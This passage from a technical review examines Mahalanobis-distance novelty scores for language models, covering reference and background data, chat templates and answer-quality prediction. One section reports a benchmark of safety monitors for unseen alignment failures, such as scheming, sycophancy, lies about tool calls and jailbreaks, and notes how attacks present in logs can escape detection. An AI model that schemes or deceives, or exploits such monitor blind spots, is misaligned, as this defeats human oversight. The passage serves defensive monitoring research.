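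$$\mathrm{RMD}(h)=2(\mu_0-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}h+\text{constant}.$$

This is a weighted sum of the coordinates, the same form that logistic regression learns. With separate covariances, RMD can also reflect differences in spread.

Ren and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on the same hidden states. It separated the nearby news inputs better than RMD did, with an AUROC of 0.997 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.959 on Newsroom. But its scores for other news and for conversations largely overlapped, while RMD's scores for other news fell between those for XSum and those for conversations.

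The classifier probably succeeds partly because its foreground data, XSum, came entirely from the BBC. Any regular feature of BBC pages that is uncommon in C4 would help to identify the articles, whether or not it affected the summariser's work. RMD uses the same contrast, so it could rely on the same shortcut. A high AUROC on news from another publisher therefore shows that the score can detect a change of source, but it is weaker evidence that the score measures how far an input is from those the summariser can handle.

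### Human-written outputs in the foreground only

For the output score, the foreground and background data also differ in who wrote the text. Ren and colleagues fitted the foreground Gaussian to the decoder's hidden states for the human-written summaries and translations in the training data, and the background Gaussian to its hidden states for the model's own outputs on C4 or ParaCrawl.

The model's own outputs on C4 served as the web-text reference partly because C4 contains no summaries. The other reason was that a model working outside its task may write badly, which would increase the contrast with the human-written texts. For example, the summariser sometimes summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". A low output RMD therefore means that a summary looks more like the human examples than like the model's output on arbitrary web pages, so the reference sets carry some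 information about quality as well as subject.

The arrangement also mixes two contrasts, task against web data and human-written against model-generated text. In use, the detector scores only model outputs. Even the model's good summaries of BBC articles may lie further from the foreground than the human-written summaries used to fit it, so a threshold should be set using held-out model outputs.

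Ren and colleagues did not test a foreground of generated outputs, so their results can't isolate the effect of using human-written references. Hofmann and colleagues appear to have used generated summaries for the foreground in their rerun. Their output MD scored 0.627 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 0.944 in the original. Adding the C4 background raised it to 0.934, close to the original RMD of 0.958. Human-written references may therefore account for much of the original output MD's performance, and a background may largely be able to replace them. The two experiments also used different sample sizes and separately trained models, so this is only a plausible reading.

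### Replacing ParaCrawl with C4

Ren and colleagues tested the choice of background directly for the translator. They split C4 documents into sentences, fitted a new background Gaussian to those and left the foreground alone. The input AUROCs were:

| Test set | MD, no background | RMD, ParaCrawl | RMD, C4 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| newstest2014 | 0.534 | 0.798 | 0.833 |
| newsdiscussdev2015 | 0.671 | 0.866 | 0.916 |
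| newsdiscusstest2015 | 0.670 | 0.863 | 0.911 |
| Law | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.269 |
| Medical | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.811 |
| Koran | 0.737 | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| IT | 0.828 | 0.959 | 0.924 |
| Subtitles | 0.900 | 0.969 | 0.985 |
| Reddit comments | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.953 |

They conclude that the method is "not particularly sensitive" to the choice of background data, and on average this is right. The mean AUROC is 0.843 with ParaCrawl and 0.840 with C4 sentences, and RMD beats MD on the same eight test sets with either background. For this translation model, using a web background at all made more difference than the choice between these two.

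However, AUROC changes in both directions across individual test sets, by about 0.04 on a typical set and by 0.12 on law. For IT, the share of pairs in which the novel sentence scores below the familiar one nearly doubles, from 4.1% to 7.6%. For newsdiscussdev2015, it falls from 13.4% to 8.4%. A builder who mainly expected software manuals would prefer ParaCrawl, and one who expected comments on news stories would prefer C4.

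Ranked by AUROC, the test sets fall in only approximately the same order of novelty under both backgrounds, although Ren and colleagues say the order is the same. IT drops from second place to fourth, and newstest2014 and medical text swap places.

The swap was also a mild test, because ParaCrawl and C4 are both large, general web crawls, and both consisted of sentences in this comparison. The result doesn't show what would happen with a background of conversations, instruction data or text from a single field. There was no similar swap for the summariser. Hofmann and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of the auxiliary data that such methods use, calling its selection "crucial" because it shapes the boundary between familiar and novel. The two positions are compatible if changing the background affects the results only when the old and new backgrounds are dissimilar.

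### Why legal text scored as familiar

On legal text, RMD did worse than chance. MD's AUROC was 0.511, so legal sentences lay about as far from the WMT15 foreground as held-out WMT15 sentences did. Subtracting the ParaCrawl distance made most legal sentences score as more familiar than the held-out ones, giving an AUROC of 0.389. Replacing ParaCrawl with C4 lowered it to 0.269. Only the background changed, so the drop must come from where legal text lies relative to the two web crawls. Legal sentences are probably more unusual in C4 than in ParaCrawl, which would make the subtracted distance larger.

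Ren and colleagues measured what share of the distinct words and short word sequences in each test set also occurred in the translator's training data, to see why legal text looked familiar. Legal text shared 48.8% of its distinct words with the training data, compared with 45.4% for held-out WMT15 text. Its average overlap across sequences of one to four words was 7.7%, compared with 8.3% for the held-out text and 2.5% to 5.1% for the other test sets. They suggest this surface similarity may have contributed to the low AUROCs.

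The other test sets broadly fit that explanation. Across all nine, the rank correlation between word overlap with the training data and the AUROC of input RMD with ParaCrawl is about −0.75, so sets with less overlap tend to be easier to detect. Nine test sets are too few to confirm the explanation, and word overlap may itself reflect similarities of subject and style.

The translation model also scored highest on legal text. Its BLEU score, which compares the wording of a translation with a human reference, was 53.8 on legal text and 41.8 on held-out WMT15 text. Its score on BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, was 0.781 on legal text and 0.674 on WMT15. A detector meant to withhold poor translations should therefore let legal sentences through, even though this counts as a failure on the benchmark.

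Similarity to the training text explains the low novelty score better than high translation quality does. The translator also had a higher BLEURT score on newstest2014 (0.731) than on the held-out text, yet RMD with ParaCrawl identified newstest2014 as novel with an AUROC of 0.798.

### Predicting quality across datasets and within them

Ren and colleagues also tested whether the scores could be used to decide which outputs to withhold. For summaries, they collected human ratings of 100 examples from each of four datasets. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the scores agreed with the ratings. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. They reversed the sign of the novelty scores so that a positive tau means higher scores go with worse summaries.

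With all four datasets together, tau was 0.385 for output RMD, 0.336 for input RMD and 0.300 for perplexity, which is high when the model assigned low probability to its own words. Within XSum alone, tau fell to 0.053 for output RMD and 0.015 for input RMD, but only to 0.256 for perplexity. Much of RMD's apparent predictive power therefore came from differences between the datasets. Summaries of XSum articles had an average rating of 0.70 on a scale up to 1, while summaries of SAMSum conversations averaged 0.38, so a score that only separated conversations from articles would still partly predict the ratings.

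Output RMD carried some information within the unfamiliar datasets, with a tau of 0.314 on SAMSum and 0.214 on Reddit stories, compared with only 0.133 and 0.017 for input RMD. This fits the idea that the output reference captures something about bad writing, though estimates from 100 examples per dataset are quite uncertain.

Perplexity and RMD worked better together than alone. Adding each summary's percentile rank on perplexity to its percentile rank on output RMD gave a tau of 0.415 over all four datasets. In translation, input RMD alone was a weaker predictor than perplexity (a tau of 0.195 against 0.286), but adding their percentile ranks raised tau to 0.361.

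The logistic regression classifier predicted summary quality less well than RMD did, despite its better AUROCs on nearby news. Its tau over all four datasets was 0.233 for inputs and 0.213 for outputs. Once a score separates XSum from everything else, widening that separation does not help distinguish mildly unfamiliar text from text the model can't summarise well.

### Distances without a background

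In *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) tested background-free density scores on more models and more kinds of novelty. Their novel inputs included texts from other fields or in other languages, and familiar texts with the words shuffled. They compared MD with scores based on the model's output probabilities and with ensembles, which combine several separately trained models.

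MD worked very well for summarisation. Vazhentsev and colleagues fine-tuned BART models on four datasets (BBC news, emails, film reviews and debate arguments) and used each in turn as the reference. Across the 16 pairings with another dataset or with shuffled text, MD on the encoder's hidden states scored between 0.87 and 1.00, while one probability-based score fell as low as 0.22. These results are compatible with MD's 0.651 on CNN/DailyMail, because none of the pairings tested whether MD could distinguish one news publisher from another.

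With XSum as the reference set, MD detected film reviews with an AUROC of 0.87, but with film reviews as the reference set, it detected XSum articles perfectly. RDE, which first reduces the number of coordinates, rose from 0.58 to 0.98 when the two sets were swapped in the same way. XSum is far larger and covers all kinds of news, while the film-review set has about 2,700 examples on one subject. A narrow reference set makes more inputs look novel, as in the worked example. But each reference set had its own fine-tuned model, so differences between the models may also have contributed.

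The results for translation were less consistent. For an English-German model, encoder MD detected French inputs with an AUROC of 0.92 and Reddit comments with 0.75, ahead of the probability-based scores. For an English-Russian model, the best probability-based score beat encoder MD on French inputs (0.88 against 0.74), audiobook transcripts (0.98 against 0.86) and Reddit comments (0.79 against 0.72). Knowing the training set therefore does not guarantee that MD will be the better detector. The English-Russian training set was about ten times as large, which may have made its distribution broader, but the target languages also differed.

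The question-answering experiment, which is the closest to working with a chat model, shows that a reference set can work without being the model's fine-tuning data. Vazhentsev and colleagues took a T5 model that others had trained to answer questions, did no further training, and used a separate question set, RuBQ 2.0, as the reference. MD distinguished these questions from their Russian versions with an AUROC of 1.00, and from questions in another set, Mintaka, with an AUROC of 0.87.

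The detector can classify a question as familiar because it is close to the reference set, even when the model performs badly on the reference questions. A larger version of the same T5 model answered only 17% of the RuBQ questions correctly, compared with 11.6% of the Mintaka questions, so it would usually have got such a question wrong.

### What changes for a chat model

RMD is easy to calculate for a chat model, since it needs only two collections of hidden states. Ren and colleagues expected it to work in decoder-only models, the design behind GPT-3 and most chat models since, but did not test this. These models have no separate encoder, so the same network processes the request and the reply. Each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it.

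Some evidence suggests that a background could help more in a general model than in a specialised one. Ren, Fort and colleagues compared MD and RMD on BERT before and after fine-tuning it to classify user requests. Before fine-tuning, the AUROC was 0.755 for MD and 0.920 for RMD. Afterwards the two were almost equal, at 0.979 and 0.976. They conjecture that fine-tuning removes many features that do not help separate familiar from novel inputs, leaving less noise for RMD to cancel. The pattern had exceptions, including a genomics task where RMD kept a large lead after fine-tuning.

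The known foreground does not carry over to chat models. If a task calibration set replaces it, RMD measures distance from that task, so the bank customer's sonnet could get a high RMD even if the model had trained on many sonnets.

The background data also means something different for a chat model. For the summariser, C4 represented text outside its fine-tuning task. A chat model's training data is largely web text, so a high RMD may only mean that an input resembles the model's pretraining data more than the chosen task data.

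Choosing a background also means choosing its format. In the two-dimensional example, every chat message's score was 4 lower because web text is mostly prose. Suppose the builder puts the background texts inside chat messages before computing their hidden states, which gives the background a mean of 4 and a variance of 1 on the format axis. With instruction data as the foreground, the medical question now scores 1.75, the pasted passage 0.19 and the trivia question 0. With ordinary web text as the background, the passage scored 16.2 and was by far the most novel. The background covers the same subjects in both cases, so a builder who reports using C4 should also report how they presented the texts to the model.

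The human-written outputs are harder to replace. An XSum summary is usually a single sentence, and the fine-tuned model had learned to imitate that form. A chat model may answer a trivia question with a paragraph when the benchmark's reference answer is two words long. A foreground fitted to those reference answers would make even a correct reply look novel because of its length and style. Fitting the foreground to the model's own replies would remove that mismatch, but those replies would include its mistakes.

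## Web text or instruction data as one reference for a whole chat model

Someone who can't predict what a chat model's users will ask could fit one distribution for every use, without task data. General text, such as news and web pages, could stand in for the pretraining data, and a collection of instruction data could stand in for the fine-tuning data. No published experiment appears to compare scores from these two references on the same chat model. The evidence comes from older models, translation systems and monitors run on finished conversations, and the rest has to be inferred from the formula for MD.

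### Ordinary sentences as the reference

Li and colleagues used only general text, the British National Corpus, as their reference. They tested the fit on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one acceptable and one not. A sentence's score was the sum of its tokens' negative log-likelihoods, and a pair counted as correct if the unacceptable sentence scored higher. The highest accuracy was 83.0%, at layer 11 of 12 in RoBERTa. BERT did best at layer 9 and XLNet at layer 6. Accuracy fell sharply at the last layer of all three models, probably because that layer specialises in the pretraining task.

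Which anomalies raised the score also depended on the layer. In RoBERTa, word-form errors ("the boy eat the sandwich") raised it from about layer 3 or 4, but most mismatches in meaning, such as a house eating a sandwich, raised it only from about layer 9. In BERT and XLNet, only the word-form errors had a clear effect.

The Gaussian didn't detect violations of common sense at any layer, but in some cases they still affected the model's predictions. In one set of sentence pairs, prosecutors accuse either defendants or sheriffs of a crime. RoBERTa gave the more typical word a higher probability in 93.9% of these pairs, while the Gaussian at its best layer got 48.5% right, no better than guessing. So a density score can miss an oddity that shows up in the same model's output probabilities.

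Li and colleagues found 1,000 sentences sufficient. These supplied about 15,000 token vectors, or 20 for each of the 768 coordinates. At 4,096 coordinates, the same ratio requires about 80,000 vectors. Forty web pages of 2,000 tokens each would provide that many but cover at most a few dozen subjects, so a builder would do better to take a few tokens from each of several thousand pages.

Li and colleagues also changed the genre of the reference text but kept RoBERTa and the test pairs the same. Fiction gave an accuracy of 84.0%, news 82.8%, academic prose 79.7% and transcribed speech 79.5%, compared with 83.0% for all genres together. They suggest that fiction and news are closer to the test sentences in vocabulary and grammar. Mixing genres was therefore a safe choice, though a well-matched genre did slightly better. Chat messages may differ more from all of these genres than the genres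 differ from one another, so the gaps in accuracy could be larger for a chat model.

The 83% figure also depends on comparing paired sentences. Most pairs differ by one word, so differences in subject, style and length largely cancel out. A deployed detector has to rank unrelated texts, such as a question about tax and a request for a poem, and the differences between them could easily outweigh a grammatical error in one.

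### What a conversation adds to ordinary text

A fit to web text still seems to be of some use after a model is tuned for conversation. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on one billion hidden states that an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model computed for web pages. A diffusion model is a network that learns a distribution by learning to remove noise from samples of it. To test theirs, they added noise to new hidden states, used the diffusion model to remove it, and put the results back into the language model. This raised the prediction loss by 0.051 in the base model and by 0.086 in its instruction-tuned version.

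Tuning therefore changed the hidden states for web text, but not drastically. Luo and colleagues tested only web text, in extracts of up to 128 tokens, and left special tokens as they were. A conversation differs from these extracts in several ways.

Before a chat model reads a request, software wraps it in a chat template, whose special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends. Web pages don't contain these tokens, so a web-text reference doesn't include their hidden states. If a template adds 10 tokens to a 30-token request, they make up a quarter of the tokens averaged. When their hidden states differ from ordinary ones by a vector $\delta$, the average moves by $\delta/4$, and this shift alone adds a sixteenth of $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ to MD. Around a 990-token request, the same 10 tokens would add only a ten-thousandth. Short requests would therefore score as more novel than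 long ones, whatever their subject.

Leaving the template tokens out of the average removes this direct effect. An indirect effect remains, because the hidden states of later tokens still depend on the template tokens before them. Luo and colleagues excluded the start-of-sequence token from their training data. A builder has good reason to do the same, because in many models that token's hidden state is far larger than any other and can dominate an average.

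A system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, causes a similar problem. In a decoder-only model, the system prompt's hidden states are the same for every request, so they carry no information about the request. With a system prompt of 500 tokens and a request of 25, the request supplies less than 5% of the tokens in the average. The builder can average over the request's tokens alone, but the system prompt still affects their hidden states.

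Raising the threshold may not compensate for that influence. Even if the system prompt moved every averaged vector by the same amount $c$, MD would change by

$$2c^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)+c^\top\Sigma^{-1}c.$$

The second term is the same for every input, but the first term raises the scores of inputs that already deviated from the mean in the direction of the shift and lowers the scores of those that deviated in the opposite direction, so it can change the ranking. Computing the reference hidden states with the same system prompt is a better remedy.

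Length affects the score even without a template. Suppose differences in subject give each coordinate of an averaged vector a variance of 1, and tokens within a text vary independently with a variance of 20. Averaging over $T$ tokens reduces the token part to $20/T$, so the total variance is 1.01 for a 2,000-token page and 2 for a 20-token request. With 4,096 coordinates and a reference set of 2,000-token pages, a typical page scores 4,096 and a typical 20-token request scores about 8,100.

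Real tokens are correlated, so these exact figures won't hold. The builder can avoid most of the problem by cutting web pages to the lengths of typical requests. Token-level scoring doesn't make short texts score higher on average in this way, although their scores vary more. The sum that Li and colleagues used would not work for chats because it grows with every added token.

Even a web passage with the right length and format lacks a request. Inside a chat message, it looks like text that a user pasted without saying what to do with it, so a natural reply would be to ask, whereas the natural reply to a real request is an answer. The hidden states near the end of the message probably reflect this difference, which would affect a score based on the last token more than an average over the whole message. With a web-text reference, an unexplained paste may therefore score as normal and a clear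 question as slightly odd.

### Instruction data in a safety monitor

Web text also contains plenty of deception and abuse, which makes it a doubtful reference for detecting misbehaviour. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors could catch kinds of failure absent from their training. Outsiders can't tell which failures were absent from an existing safety classifier's training, so the team trained its own monitors on 533,620 examples from Tulu 3, a public instruction collection, and 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe.

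They kept seven kinds of failure out of this data, including jailbreaks, extreme sycophancy and lies about failed function calls. They concede that the pretraining data may contain some of these, but they think a monitor learns what counts as acceptable from post-training, so failures left out of that stage are novel in the relevant sense. That is also a reason to use instruction data rather than web text as the reference for this purpose.

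Guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, caught 39% of the failures on average when the threshold allowed few false alarms on ordinary safe conversations. Adding MD and perplexity raised this to 45%, a larger gain than came from using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters.

This is the closest we have to a direct test of instruction data as a broad reference, and the result is moderately encouraging. However, the six-point gain comes from MD and perplexity together, and the benchmark allows detectors to use only its own training data, so it doesn't test web text as a reference. The monitors also process finished conversations from the test sets, and hidden states might behave differently when a chat model is writing its own replies.

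### Choosing the conversations

A builder who chooses instruction data still has several decisions to make, starting with whose requests to use. With a public collection, whatever the compilers gathered counts as normal, and that may include thousands of programming exercises but few questions about bank fees. Logged requests match the deployment better. In the logs of the bank's customer-service model, overdraft questions would count as normal and the sonnet as novel. But logs also contain private information, and any attacks in them count as normal too.

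Filtering the logs for safe requests removes the obvious attacks, but the score still doesn't separate dangerous requests from unfamiliar ones. *Trust The Typical* (2026) uses a corpus of benign prompts as its reference and treats adversarial prompts, toxic content and off-topic queries all as novel. This suits an operator who wants to block all of them. Hardly any queries are off-topic for a general assistant, so this approach would need a corpus covering nearly everything people legitimately ask it.

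A builder also has to decide whether to use examples on which the chat model was tuned. Tuning may have changed how the model represents those texts, so new requests of the same kind could look more novel than they should. Setting a threshold requires examples held out of the Gaussian fit, but holding them out doesn't solve this problem if the model has already trained on them. Outsiders often can't tell whether a public collection was used to train a commercial model. If the developer published the list of tuning examples, a builder could score examples from the same source that were and weren't used in tuning, and check whether the average scores differ.

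Feng and colleagues set aside 2,160 safe conversations from the same distribution as their labelled data, enough to set a 1% false-alarm rate with a sampling error of about 0.2 percentage points.

The choice of responses depends on which tokens the detector scores. In a decoder-only model, the reply can't affect the hidden states of the request before it. A detector that scores only single-turn requests can therefore ignore the responses in the reference set. Agnimo and colleagues, however, averaged over only the generated tokens, so the source of the replies affected every token in the average.

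Replies in public collections are written by people or by other models, so their style differs from the chat model's, as it does with a benchmark's reference answers. Using the chat model's own replies as the reference avoids this mismatch but treats the model's usual faults as normal. A model that routinely flatters its users would get low novelty scores when it flatters them.

Three of the test sets from Feng and colleagues show why a builder might need to score the replies. They cover scheming, extreme sycophancy and attempts to control the user. Their prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, and only the final reply is unusual. A score based on the prompts alone should therefore do no better than chance, and an average over the whole conversation would weaken the signal by including familiar text.

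In multi-turn conversations, users often send follow-ups such as "now make it shorter", but a reference set of single requests contains nothing like them. Longer conversations also have more template tokens, a longer context and earlier replies from the model. A density score based on single-turn data may therefore flag a conversation only because it is long. The builder can include conversations of several lengths and score only the latest turn, or keep a separate threshold for each turn number.

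The mix of languages and topics has a stronger effect than it might seem. Suppose a group makes up a share $p$ of the reference set, has the same internal covariance as the rest, and has a mean $D$ standard deviations away. After pooling, its distance from the overall mean adds

$$\frac{(1-p)^2D^2}{1+p(1-p)D^2}$$

to its average MD. However large $D$ is, this can't exceed $(1-p)/p$.

| Share of the reference set | Added MD, $D=10$ | Added MD, $D=50$ | Upper limit |
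|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 2,500 | none |
| 1% | 49 | 95 | 99 |
| 5% | 16 | 19 | 19 |
| 10% | 8.1 | 9.0 | 9 |

With 4,096 coordinates, the scores of ordinary examples have a standard deviation of about 91. A group that makes up 1% of the reference set therefore scores little more than one standard deviation above average, even if it lies very far from everything else. If that 1% were left out of the reference set, a group at $D=50$ would score about 27 standard deviations above average.

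This helps the builder when the group is harmless. Feng and colleagues include 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili to measure false alarms on unfamiliar but acceptable text. They note that developers can add such text to the training data so that it no longer counts as novel. The table suggests that a Gaussian would need only a small share of Swahili examples.

The same arithmetic works against the builder when 1% of the logged requests are attacks of one type. A detector fitted to those logs would be very unlikely to flag that type as novel, although it could still flag a different type. Filtering the reference set may therefore matter more than enlarging it.

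### Several clusters and one Gaussian

Broad data is likely to form groups. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) gives an example of such grouping in the hidden states of translation encoders, plotted along their two main directions of variation. The points form several clusters, with the overall mean marked among them. Darrin and colleagues conclude that MD wrongly assumes a single cluster.

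Their models were specialised translators, so instruction data covering code, fiction and medical advice would probably have at least as many clusters. A single Gaussian fitted to that data can give low scores to points between the clusters, as in the worked example with groups at −5 and +5.

This damage is limited because the means of $k$ clusters differ in at most $k-1$ directions, and the gaps between them inflate the pooled covariance only in those directions. With 20 clusters in 4,096 coordinates, at least 4,077 directions are unaffected, provided the clusters have similar internal covariances. A single Gaussian remains sensitive to an input that differs in those unaffected directions. It fails when an input is novel mainly as an unusual combination of known groups, such as a legal argument written in the style of computer code.

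In Darrin and colleagues' detection results, MD fails less often than the plots suggest. The alternative they propose in the table finds the reference example whose output probabilities are most similar to those for the new input, and it makes no assumption about clusters. For the dialogue test, they used a chatbot fine-tuned on task-oriented conversations, which served as the familiar case. The novel cases included telephone calls, meetings and scripted scenes.

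| Novel inputs | AUROC, MD | AUROC, closest reference output |
|---|---|---|
| Other languages | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Other subject areas | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Other kinds of dialogue | 0.84 | 0.86 |

MD did better on other languages and worse on other subject areas, where clusters may have contributed to the gap. But the comparison changes both the data and the method, since MD uses hidden states and the alternative uses output probabilities. Li and colleagues tested the effect of clusters more directly by fitting different numbers of Gaussians to the same RoBERTa hidden states. A single Gaussian reached 83.0% accuracy, a mixture of eight reached 84.9%, and a mixture of sixteen reached 82.7%. A single Gaussian was therefore nearly as accurate as the best mixture for ordinary sentences scored token by token. Averaged vectors for whole conversations could form more distinct groups.

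Luo and colleagues' diffusion model can represent clusters without anyone choosing how many there are. It generated hidden states whose Fréchet distance from real ones was 5.93, compared with 2.60 between two samples of real hidden states. But the Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances. A Gaussian with the right mean and covariance would score perfectly while missing every cluster, so these figures can't show whether a chat model needs the more complex fit. Luo and colleagues used their model to steer and interpret the language model, and testing it as a novelty score would help settle whether the added complexity is needed.

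One experiment by Darrin and colleagues comes closer to using a broad reference for a general model. They asked BLOOMZ, a multilingual language model tuned to follow instructions, to translate sentences into English. The familiar sentences were in languages known to be in its training data, and the novel ones were in German, on which its developers had not specifically trained it. MD had an AUROC of 0.66 for separating the two groups. At a threshold that caught 95% of the German sentences, it would also have flagged 89% of the familiar ones.

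A reference set of many languages may make another language look less unusual, which could explain the drop from 0.92 with the specialised translators. But the models also differed in size and training, and BLOOMZ's training data may have included some German incidentally. Darrin and colleagues chose specialised models for their main tests partly because it is hard to define a novel input for a multilingual or conversational model. The BLOOMZ result may reflect that difficulty as much as any fault in MD.

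MD was also a poor guide to translation quality when the subject changed. A threshold that removed 20% of the familiar sentences removed 63% of those from other subject areas. The translations that users would still see from those areas were no better on average, and their BLEU score fell slightly from 43.3 to 43.1.

### Does substitute data distort the covariance?

A recent argument suggests that a covariance fitted to substitute data could be worse than no covariance at all. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, make it about a different matrix, the covariance of a model's parameters. They ask how much a prediction would change if the parameters moved within the range that the training data allow. If $g$ measures how sensitive the prediction is to each parameter, the uncertainty is approximately

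$$g^\top\operatorname{Cov}[\theta]\,g.$$

The correct covariance depends on the data that trained the model. If it is computed from substitute data, the parameters the model uses heavily on that data look well determined and the others look uncertain, so the uncertainty estimate is too low for inputs similar to the substitute data and too high for the rest. Grünefeld and colleagues replace the covariance matrix with the identity, which treats all parameters alike.

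They tested this on a small classifier they had fine-tuned on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion group posts. They estimated the covariance from all the posts, from a representative sample, and from posts on one broad subject at a time. The table shows each subject's average uncertainty relative to the estimate from all the posts, scaled so that every row averages about 1. Without distortion, every entry would be 1.

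| Source of the covariance | Science | Computing | Recreation | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative sample | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 0.80 |
| Identity matrix | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| Science posts | 0.66 | 1.15 | 0.72 | 1.46 |
| Recreation posts | 0.84 | 1.54 | 0.47 | 1.15 |
| Talk posts | 1.01 | 1.88 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Computing posts | 0.65 | 0.28 | 1.18 | 1.88 |

Each estimate from a single subject gave that subject the lowest uncertainty. The identity matrix also kept the ranking of inputs closer to the ranking from all the posts, with a rank correlation of 0.979 against 0.920 to 0.962 for the single-subject estimates. Only three of the ten combinations of subjects distorted the results less than the identity matrix did, and one combination of three subjects was nearly as bad as the worst single subject. Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that "ignorance may be preferable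 to bias," since a builder without the training data can't tell which mixture will work.

How much this objection matters for a hidden-state score depends on what the score is for. Parameter uncertainty has a correct value determined by the real training data, so substitute data gives the wrong value. The covariance in MD describes whatever the builder has chosen to treat as normal, so there is no truer version for the bank's own data to distort. If the aim is to flag requests unlike the bank's expected traffic, text similar to that traffic should score low.

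The objection does apply when the builder claims to measure distance from the model's training data. A reference set of programming conversations would make programming look too familiar and medicine too novel, much as each estimate built from newsgroup posts on a single subject made that subject look more familiar.

Even in that case, switching to the identity matrix isn't an obvious improvement. For hidden states, it turns MD into ordinary squared distance from a mean, and the mean still comes from the substitute data. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the full covariance of the British National Corpus gave an accuracy of 83.0%, even though RoBERTa was not trained on that corpus, while a covariance with equal variance in every direction gave 75.2%. A substitute covariance can therefore contain enough real structure to outweigh its bias. *Trust The Typical* likewise attributes much better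 separation of safe and toxic text to the covariance of its safe data.

Grünefeld and colleagues justify the identity matrix partly with theoretical results on the parameters of large networks, and those results don't apply to hidden states. They also don't treat parameter uncertainty as a measure of novelty. They chose not to validate their method by detecting unfamiliar inputs, because an input can be far from the training data without making the prediction uncertain. A builder who distrusts the reference set can use shrinkage as a compromise.

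The newsgroup experiment also gives some support to broad references. The representative sample caused less distortion than the identity matrix, so the main danger is a substitute that covers the wrong subjects. Whether a public instruction collection is representative enough has to be measured, which is possible with a few models.

### Models with published training data

Darrin and colleagues had the training sets for the translation models they tested, so they could say with some confidence which inputs were familiar to the models. A similar test is possible with the chat model Olmo 3 because its developers publish the data from its training stages. A builder could fit one Gaussian to a sample of Olmo 3's instruction data and another to a sample of the same size from a public substitute, then score the same held-out conversations with both. The builder could then repeat the comparison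 with Olmo 3's pretraining data and an unrelated web crawl.

Setting both detectors to flag 5% of held-out examples from the real data and comparing which conversations they flag would be more useful than comparing raw averages, which would reveal little. Breaking the results down by subject and language would reveal the bias in the newsgroup table, since a detector fitted to a substitute with too little medical text would flag medical questions more often than one fitted to the real data.

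Grünefeld and colleagues tested their uncertainty estimates on an earlier OLMo model, but they compared substitute and real covariances only on the small newsgroup classifier. A similar comparison of hidden states from an open chat model would need no new training. The result would strictly apply only to that model, since a company with unpublished data may have used a very different mix. But if a carefully chosen public collection failed to match an open model's training data, there would be little reason to trust it as a substitute for a closed model's.

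## Only responses judged correct as the reference, within and across tasks

To detect a model's wrong answers without using its training data, one can ask the model a set of questions, check its answers, and fit the density score only to the correct ones. Vazhentsev and colleagues did this in their 2025 work on token-level scores because pretraining data is mostly secret and a model's performance on it would be uneven. They tested the method on eleven datasets of summaries and questions, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The paper labels only a third model, Mistral 7B, "Instruct", so the Llama and Gemma models were probably base versions, and most of the results apply to chat models only by analogy.

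### From checked answers to a score for each layer

The method starts from a task calibration set of 408 to 5,000 prompts, depending on the dataset. The model answers every prompt, and a quality metric $Q$ grades each answer. If $t$ is a token in the answer $y$ and $h_l(t)$ is its hidden state at layer $l$, the reference set for that layer is

$$\mathcal{E}_l=\{h_l(t): t\in y,\ Q(y)>\tau\},$$

where $\tau$ is the pass mark. On five datasets with short or easily checked answers (SciQ, CoQA, TriviaQA, MMLU and GSM8k), an answer passed only if it exactly matched the reference answer. On the other six, which contain summaries and longer answers, it passed if its AlignScore was above 0.3. AlignScore is a trained model's estimate of how well one text supports another.

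The filter accepts or rejects whole answers. A medical answer with an AlignScore of 0.35 adds all its tokens to the reference, including those in any unsupported claims, while one that scores 0.25 adds none, even if half of it is right.

Each layer then gets one Gaussian, fitted to the tokens that passed. The score of a new answer at that layer is the average MD of its tokens. This differs from the MD of the averaged vector $\bar h$. With the same mean and covariance in both cases,

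$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{MD}(h_t)=\mathrm{MD}(\bar h)+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}S),$$

where $S$ is the covariance of the tokens within the answer. The last term is what averaging first throws away. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate the loss with a toy example in which familiar and novel texts have the same average, so that only their token-level structure tells them apart.

Scoring tokens also provides far more vectors for the fit. Two thousand answers of 100 tokens each give 200,000 token vectors but only 2,000 averaged vectors, one per answer, which is too few for an invertible covariance matrix in Llama's 4,096 dimensions. Some of the advantage of token-level scoring may therefore come from a better covariance estimate.

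Vazhentsev and colleagues found a large advantage for token-level scores. Sequence-level MD, RMD and RDE mostly had PRRs near or below zero, whichever layer they used. In the layer-by-layer comparison, token-level MD did better on five of the six datasets, usually in the middle layers, and about equally well on the sixth, the SamSum conversations. Sequence-level scores were useful only on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems. GSM8k had just 2,000 calibration prompts, so a shortage of vectors can't fully explain why these scores failed on the other datasets.

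For token-level RMD, the background Gaussian comes from the model's unfiltered answers to prompts in another dataset. The paper calls this "some background dataset" and mentions C4 only as an example when it defines RMD in general. The experiments used the LM-Polygraph toolkit, whose *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.relative_mahalanobis_distance* describes the background for the sequence-level score only as large general-purpose data. The exact background used for the published token-level figures is therefore unconfirmed.

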